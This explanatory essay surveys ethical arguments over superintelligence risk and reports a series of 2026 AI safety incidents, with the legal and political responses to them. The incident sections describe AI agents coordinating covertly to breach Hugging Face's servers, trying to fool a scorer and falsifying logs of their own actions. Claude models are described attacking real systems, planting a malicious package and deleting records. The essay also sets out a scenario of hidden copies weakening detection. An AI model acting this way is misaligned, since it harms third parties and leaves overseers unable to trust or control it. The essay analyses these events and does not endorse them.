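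Häggström makes a similar objection. He cares about future generations, a preference left out of Bostrom's analysis, which is based mostly on how long people live and how well they feel. He thinks that if you asked the average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, they would most likely express disbelief that anyone could ask such a question, rather than answer 95% or 1%.

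Häggström offers no survey to support this, and other evidence is mixed. Birth rates are falling in most countries and governments run up debts that later taxpayers will have to repay, but governments also plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a study in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not see extinction as uniquely bad. Another commenter answered that people can care less about the future than about their own families without being indifferent to it.

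Bostrom's critics sometimes understate how much he concedes. He treats the person-affecting view as one faction in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some say. He thinks it worth finding out what that faction would vote for, but doesn't claim that its view is correct. He accepts that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but adds that concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. The wish that the world not end would need a separate analysis, which he left for future work.

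Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom recommend haste and then disown the recommendation. He worries most about powerful readers. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes many ways AI could go wrong, but insists on pressing ahead and ends with "We have no time to lose." Häggström considers this the attitude of someone who might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone else. That is a guess about Amodei's character and doesn't show that his reasoning is wrong. The complaint about Bostrom is fairer, because readers are more likely to remember the comparison with surgery than the assumption behind it.

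Another objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction for a chance at immortality, the probability of anyone being alive now would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Bostrom could reply that the gamble needs to succeed only once, but every generation that believed it had found the cure would have said the same.

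### Precaution

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version of the precautionary principle is too vague to settle much about AI. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a stricter one in 2006. People should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if the following conditions hold:

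1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The outcomes are realistic.
3. At least one option could lead to a result that people can't accept.
4. People care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees them.

The rule doesn't forbid all AI. The Swedish mammography trial gave doctors good estimates of how AI performs at screening, and the worst likely outcome is some missed cancers. The rule's first and third conditions aren't met, so a hospital can weigh benefits and drawbacks in the usual way.

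Superintelligence meets the first three conditions more easily. As Häggström notes, there are no reliable estimates of the danger, and nobody could accept extinction. People disagree about whether extinction is a realistic outcome, but *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. These estimates are opinions, but they are a good reason not to treat the danger as a fantasy.

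The fourth condition is the most problematic. A healthy 20-year-old who would be content with an ordinary lifespan may care little about living to 1,000, while the parent of a dying child cares very much about what superintelligence might offer. So the rule forbids a launch if people are broadly satisfied with what they can expect without one, but doesn't settle whether a launch is acceptable if they aren't.

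The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, because doing nothing also has grave dangers. A superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would otherwise wipe out humanity. If extinction is the worst outcome of both building it and waiting, comparing worst outcomes gives no reason to choose one over the other.

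A defender of precaution can reply that extinction, unlike a pause, is irreversible. This argument is stronger for short delays than for permanent bans. Suppose the other dangers that superintelligence would remove have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year. A two-year delay would then add about 0.2% to the risk of extinction, while a century's delay would add about 10%. Someone who favors precaution could therefore support a pause but oppose a permanent ban.

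Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers, who he says should have to show that a system's risk is small before they release it. He won't name an acceptable level of risk, but he discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying this limit separately to each new model. If every release had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

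The risks probably aren't independent, since a model that closely resembles a safe one is likely to be safe too. But to keep the total risk below 2% over 35 equally dangerous releases, companies would have to keep the risk of each to about 0.06%. Häggström doubts that today's safety tests could show that a risk is that low. Testers can't try every situation a system will face, and a system that is able and inclined to deceive them might behave well only while they are watching. If he is right, no developer could meet the burden of proof for a superintelligence at present, so a rule that looks like an ordinary safety inspection would in effect ban superintelligence.

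### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't need a special rule for uncertainty, because they expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) breaks its case into premises, which come down to this:

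1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to act in pursuit of goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can prevent this if they act forcefully enough.

It helps to separate the premises because each has its own critics. MIRI supports the first with examples such as the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional in a match to never losing to one. It also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Few people who have followed METR's measurements would now expect progress to stop at human level, though some expect it to slow. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for the second premise, because the agents persistently pursued an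 aim that nobody had approved.

The other premises are more controversial. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking count against the third, Richards and colleagues' point that AI depends on human workers counts against the fourth, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation count against the fifth.

If someone gives each of the first four premises a 90% chance of being true when the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66%. At 70% each it is 24%, and at 50% each it is 6%. The book's title requires near certainty about all four. The case for a ban requires less, since even 6% is three times the risk that Aaronson would tolerate. The fifth premise matters just as much, because a ban that some countries secretly break might leave the least careful developers in the lead.

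Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence, which is true of everyone now alive. But people who die of old age over the next century leave behind children, cities and languages, unlike people who die in an AI takeover. The two outcomes are equally bad only if nothing counts except the lives of people who exist today. Bostrom's reply is a better argument against a permanent ban, and Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's.

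### Dignity

The Catholic Church objects to treating people as quantities in a calculation. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican teaches that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, and doesn't depend on skills, achievements or the ability to work. An unconscious patient therefore has the same dignity as a Nobel Prize winner, and both would keep it even if machines outperformed them at everything. The Vatican also teaches that people must never violate this dignity for efficiency, and must judge means as well as ends.

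This argument has a secular counterpart. Immanuel Kant distinguished between things with a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, and persons, who have dignity and can't be replaced. On either account, a company can't justify killing people by pointing out that more people will benefit.

Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. A government that builds a motorway knows that drivers will die on it, but few people would call this an attack on human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova* doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be before taking the risk becomes wrong. Sick people have dignity too, and a ban that left them to die could also treat them as mere numbers. Dignity is therefore more useful for ruling out certain reasons, such as the argument that a better world would justify a few billion deaths, than for deciding whether a 1% risk is too high.

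The Catholic Church partly agrees with both sides of the distraction debate. The Vatican says that existential risk "demands serious attention" but calls the misuse of AI by malicious people more immediate and pressing. It also warns against idolatry, because people who look to a superior machine for meaning may become enslaved to their own creation. Hardin reports that Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

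### Happy machines in place of people

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about a universe full of blissful AI systems. He thinks they may not see extinction as a disaster, unlike everyone else in this dispute so far, including those who would risk it.

A utilitarian could reach this conclusion by simple arithmetic. Suppose the resources that support one happy person could instead run 1,000 digital minds, each just as happy. Replacing eight billion happy people with digital minds would then raise the number of happy lives to eight trillion. Someone who wants the largest total, and who thinks it makes no difference whether a happy mind is human, has no obvious reason to oppose the replacement.

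The researcher Matthew Barnett, in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, expects future AI systems to have interests that matter morally and argues that we shouldn't discriminate against them on arbitrary grounds. He concludes that they might create as much value as humans, or more. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he says the usual case for delay looks utilitarian but depends on non-utilitarian assumptions. He argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that preventing AI from replacing humanity may have roughly neutral value for a strict utilitarian. He still considers alignment work clearly beneficial for anyone who cares about the human species or people alive today.

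David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the AI industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution, and that many of them had said so publicly, according to openparliament.ca. Such public remarks show that some people hold this view, but not how common it is inside AI companies or whether the people who hold it make the decisions.

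Effective altruists, many of whom are sympathetic to utilitarianism, replied to Hendrycks in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One argued that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems may be unable to feel anything, may suffer, or may build a future with little happiness in it. The same participant argued that an uncomfortable conclusion doesn't prove impartiality wrong, since slave owners would also have disliked being told that everyone's interests count equally. Another added that even someone who wants a universe of happy machines has to solve alignment first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it happened to have.

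That last point is the most useful in practice, because it gives people with very different values the same reason to be careful. But that reason would no longer protect humanity once someone learned to build happy machines reliably. A utilitarian could then argue that there is room for both humans and machines. If the Virgo Supercluster has ten trillion stars, leaving the Sun to humanity would deprive the machines of only one ten-trillionth of them. A strict maximiser would still want the Sun, so people who find this unacceptable have to reject strict maximising.

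*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) suggests that an agent should multiply each being's well-being *w* by its connectedness *c* to the agent, and add up the results. A friend with a well-being of 10 and a connectedness of 0.2 would contribute 2. A million AI systems, each with a well-being of 10 but a connectedness of one ten-millionth, would contribute only 1 in total. On this view, no one has to hand the world over to strangers simply because there are so many of them.

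However, the same formula also reduces the weight of human strangers. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* calculates from Hendrycks's illustrative figures that each person matters to himself about 360 billion times as much as a foreigner he has never met. Enjoying one meal would then matter more than feeding everyone in India. Hendrycks has identified a real danger in counting all minds equally, but his alternative would excuse much of the indifference to distant people that critics of the AI industry complain about.

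The difficulty also arises outside utilitarianism and AI companies. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and machines. They find that all three endorse principles that could greatly lower the priority of human interests, but play down how radical the consequences might be.

### A two-year pause

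The approaches are easier to compare when applied to the same question. Suppose the leading countries agreed that for two years nobody would train a system more capable than the best of December 2026. People could keep using existing systems, safety research would continue, and inspectors would visit the large data centres.

About 124 million people would die during those two years. If the risk of extinction at launch is 20%, the pause would increase the expected number of survivors by cutting that risk by about 1.3 percentage points, even if a superintelligence could have saved everyone who died in the meantime. If the risk fell by a tenth of its level each year, it would drop by 3.8 points over the two years, nearly three times as much as necessary. If it fell by only a hundredth each year, it would drop by 0.4 points, and the pause would reduce the expected number of survivors.

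| Approach | A two-year pause | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the lives of people alive today | Worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.3 points | Safety research makes little progress |
| Consent | Acceptable, and a chance to ask the public | Governments impose it without a vote and keep extending it |
| Fairness | Acceptable if governments use the time to decide who will benefit | The poor would have received the cures early |
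| Descendants and culture | Strongly in favour, since two years is very short compared with humanity's future | The pause raises the risk, for example by moving work to secret projects |
| Precaution | In favour, because governments can reverse it | Waiting carries a comparable risk of catastrophe |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban | Far better than no pause, but too short | Researchers learn how to give a superintelligence the right goals |
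| Dignity | Permitted, and required if going ahead would mean treating people as expendable | The pause abandons sick people whom safer systems could help |
| Counting happy AI systems equally with people | In favour if misaligned AI would be unhappy or destructive; otherwise roughly neutral | Evidence about whether AI systems can feel anything |

None of these approaches rules out the pause, and most favour it if it makes superintelligence safer. On all of them, the two years would be of little use if developers just waited for permission to resume. They differ on what should happen after the pause. Bostrom's calculation might then support a launch at a risk of 16%, Häggström would want a vote first, and Yudkowsky and Soares would want the ban to continue until someone could show that a superintelligence wouldn't kill everyone.

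## AI agents cause serious incidents and the debate enters politics, 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people who feared losing control of AI had to rely mostly on theory and laboratory tests. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. By December, the fear of losing control had reached the courts, Congress and the office of the British prime minister.

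### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task by itself, had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code known as a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

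Agents that were stuck on these tasks found that they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning when it found the others: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The paper reports that within five days, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

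The agents worked out how to generate the flags within hours. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, where most of them looked for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how they had obtained the flags.

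Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. Some agents refused to take part. But according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

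The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries. The tests were small, and the false entries were aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is only partly reassuring, because a false record that fools a scorer might also fool a person.

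Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators had AI models read most of the records because there were so many. One of these models had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved towards Hugging Face, but it doesn't cover the following week, when agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

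OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted much of the blame. During training, it had unintentionally rewarded some forms of cheating. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In later experiments, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made such break-ins rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. By late August, the company had put its largest planned training run on hold.

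### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a longer assessment. The four incidents were as follows:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
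- Claude Opus 4.7 had orders to attack a fictional company. It attacked a real one with a similar name, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- A research model that Anthropic uses internally broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

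A mistake in the set-up had left all four models connected to the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing their targets as simulated. It changed its view after researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident, editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm. In a staged version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models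 did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic had a reason to be lenient because it was investigating itself. Its second verdict is easier to believe because it was harsher than the first, and the company has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Anthropic also searched 481 million records and found no further cases as serious, but this search could also have missed cases, since its first search missed one of the four incidents.

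Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the faulty set-up doesn't explain these actions.

### How close this came to losing control

The incidents contained some parts of the catastrophe that people had feared for decades, but not others.

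| Part of the feared catastrophe | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts that nobody requested | Yes | Yes, though the models had orders to hack a practice target |
| Cooperation between agents | Yes, on a large scale | No, each worked alone |
| Deceiving people | Rarely; they mostly tried to fool the scorer | Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence |
| Aims beyond the task | Some sought access that might be useful to the group | None found |
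| People unable to stop them | No, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice | No |

Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as loss of control depends on the definition. For several days, nobody at OpenAI was reliably directing or constraining the agents, so the attack meets the UN panel's definition. It doesn't meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI could regain control by ending the tests. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond similarly distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control.

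The 11 days are more worrying than the choice of definition. Wiener warned that an off switch helps only people who know when to press it, and OpenAI's staff didn't know until an alarm prompted them to look. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have prevented this attack, provided the agents had not also learned to hide their reasoning.

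Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, described the break-in as the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within about six months, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode, Cotra suggested that people may never get a clearer warning.

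Cotra knows the evidence as well as anyone outside OpenAI, but nobody can measure how close we are to an event that has never happened. The second half may be harder than the first, because agents would have to keep deceiving people for months to take over a company, whereas in July most of them were trying to pass a test. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that the public evidence can't rule out hidden copies still running inside OpenAI, though he doubts that there are any. The gap in the evidence is a good reason to investigate the missing week, but it doesn't justify assuming that hidden copies exist.

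The damage was limited. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but its *'Warning shots' for AI* concedes that such incidents have not yet done significant harm. Still, the break-in at Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, so it was a present harm as well as evidence about what more capable agents might do.

### Warnings from inside the companies

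On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Welch (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

Two researchers still working at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems, thought that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and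 added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and worries about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

In October, Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Irving sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than people, and thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Irving wants a pause now because experts may not settle their basic disagreements until it is too late to change course.

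Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that nobody has a scientific way to determine such odds, and that "doom" can mean anything from extinction to the collapse of civilisation, though Hubinger and Irving both seem to be estimating the chance that everyone dies. Irving doesn't claim that his 50% is precise, and gives it to show how many basic questions are still open. But uncertainty alone doesn't make the odds even, just as knowing nothing about a lottery doesn't give someone a 50% chance of winning it. The figure deserves attention because Irving has spent almost a decade on the problem, although others with similar experience give quite different figures.

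In Charles Jones's simplest model, where AI raises income by 10% a year, the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%, or about 15% over ten years. Under this model, AI development should continue for now if Hubinger's "more than 10%" means 12%, but AI should be shut down if it means 20%. Irving's 50% would be acceptable only if the risk were spread over more than 40 years.

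Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, was also becoming more alarmed. He had expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce that risk.

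### Was it marketing?

Anthropic went public ten weeks after Coxon's resignation. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on the first day. People understandably suspected a sales campaign. VandeHei and Allen mention critics who have revived the charge that AI companies profit from alarm about their products. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* jokingly paraphrased Anthropic's first disclosure as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

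Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the theory that the Hugging Face attack was marketing ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, didn't notice for days and had to deal with the police. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the facts don't depend on his account. Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted causing it.

The theory fits the warnings no better. A company trying to impress investors would hardly want a senior researcher to announce that it has no plan for making its future products safe. Coxon had already resigned. The rise in the share price shows that the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but it doesn't show that they attracted any. Critics have a stronger case when they compare what companies say with what they do. Gaydio cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to let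 Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release.

### Two arguments that the danger is misconceived

Some critics accept that the incidents happened but think people have misunderstood them. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra for the magazine *Noema*, argues that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet too stupid to notice that its orders have become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. Archer and Suhendra believe language models can't do this. They call the models "plot extenders", which carry on a story that has already begun. On this view, the break-ins show the limits of AI's general intelligence, but can still be dangerous.

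This description fits Mythos 5 rather well, since it began by assuming it was in a simulation and interpreted nearly every new fact to fit that assumption. The description fits other models less well. Some of OpenAI's agents did reconsider and refuse, and Anthropic's research model stopped when it realised its victims were real. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right, a machine that can't question its plan is dangerous for the same reason as Wiener's bottle factory.

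The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear AI mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes and answers him.

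Scott Alexander, a blogger, replies that his argument doesn't need a precise theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. He adds that different abilities tend to improve together. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. Alexander also quotes Pinker's 2023 remark about AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and lists what models have learned to do since.

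Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving, but Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. A machine can't learn how a new drug affects the liver by thinking alone, and if it has to run trials, people have time to notice what it is doing. This offers less protection for tasks such as mathematics and hacking, which don't require a laboratory.

### "Stealing all the attention"

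Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, revived the distraction argument on 2 November in an interview with Axios. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, quotes him as saying that people should of course worry about the apocalypse, but that he has "1,000 other things" to worry about that are already going to happen. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He also thinks people are neglecting the good AI could do in schools and hospitals.

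Kate Crawford contrasted hypothetical machines with discrimination that had already been measured when she made the charge in 2016. Most of Mollick's examples are still in the future, but they are nearer and more certain than superintelligence. He fears that talk of extinction will stop people from making choices about jobs and schools while they still can. This seems a better argument than the older one, because companies that have reorganised around automation will find it hard to change back.

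Other AI issues are also getting attention, contrary to the claim that existential risk is taking all of it. Americans voted in the midterm elections the day after the interview appeared, and the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the campaign's AI issues. Protecting workers also ranked high in the opinion surveys.

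Branko Marcetic made a version of the charge in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* in September. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, a more sweeping view is common among American left-wing writers. They regard a language model as a program that merely guesses the next word and the excitement about it as a confidence trick, which would make the warnings about extinction part of the trick.

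Transformer gives a sympathetic explanation for the suspicion. Company heads say their technology might destroy the world and then build it, so people new to the subject conclude that they can't mean it. But if AI programs can't do anything useful, they won't take many jobs either, so people who hold this view have little reason to prepare for unemployment. They also have to explain how AI programs were able to break into Hugging Face if all they do is guess words.

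### Harm from AI that works too well

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to a different harm, AI companies' use of famous mathematical problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that the declaration came about a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

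A student who spends four years failing to prove a conjecture still learns the subject and may invent a method that others can use. If a company proves the conjecture overnight, the world gains a theorem, but the method may never be invented and the student may never become a mathematician.

Biased hiring software does harm because it works badly, so an engineer can reduce the harm by improving it, whereas AI harms mathematics because it works well, and improving it makes the harm worse. The harm to mathematics is a present harm, since it affects people alive today, but it wouldn't exist without highly capable AI, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" can describe it. Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions can describe it because they separate how advanced a system is from how soon it affects people.

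Not everyone agrees that this is a harm. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He points out that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb, and that mathematicians could work together to interpret what AI produces. This may be true for a generation, but young people learn to do such work partly by struggling with unsolved problems.

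The declaration's signatories also hold that the outcome will largely depend on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology". The economist Tyler Cowen objects that they give no argument for this. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) expects similar changes in economics and finds them disturbing, partly because his own status depends on the old ways of thinking, but he still thinks the benefits to his field will be enormous. Concern about status may also influence the Fields medallists who signed, since they have so much of it to lose, but more than 7,000 other people had signed within a week.

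Some mathematicians worry about extinction too. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who refused to sign his fellow medallists' letter (*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, 2026), has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research. Tsimerman changed careers both because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and because he was afraid that AI might kill everyone.

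Gowers had always worried more about climate change and isn't sure how much to worry about AI. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation counts only people alive today, so it avoids the objections to counting people in the far future. But it is doubtful whether mathematicians can lower the risk that much. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more.

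### Courts, elections and treaties

Some of the pressure for political action came from the industry. In July, nearly 1,400 technology company employees asked the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown. Platformer lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, and reports that investors dismissed the idea as self-serving. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham for a new treaty on AI, according to Gaydio.

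The incidents led to two official actions in the United States. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission used its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

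Others tried to stop the development of advanced AI. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies to block further work on the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The magazine *Reason* objects, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the bill would apply to systems that already exist.

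On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

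| Action | Harms it names | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit | The attack on Hugging Face and the danger to the public | Mostly present damage |
| Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Possible harm to consumers through unsafe products, weak privacy or misleading claims | Present conduct |
| Nonprofits' suit | A threat to humanity | Future danger, under laws on present business practices |
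| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems that might lead to it | Future danger |
| November elections | Lost jobs, electricity bills, children's use of chatbots | Both, but mostly present damage |
| Manchester Compact | AI that escapes human control; safety incidents | Both, but mostly future danger |

Courts usually act on wrongs that have already been committed, so California's lawyers began with a break-in. The nonprofits want to prevent something that hasn't happened, so they have to argue that the companies are acting unfairly now. They cite the company leaders' own warnings about extinction. The nonprofits can ask why the leaders carried on if those warnings were sincere, and the Federal Trade Commission may take an interest if the leaders were exaggerating to attract customers.

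More voters have had a high electricity bill than have encountered a rogue AI agent, so candidates have more to gain by campaigning on electricity bills. Even so, AI doesn't seem to have decided many races. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds an effect only in some local contests and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which makes strong legislation more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

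Congress will then have to choose what to do first. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the new session, while many voters heard promises about jobs and children. One law could cover both, as the European Union's AI Act did.

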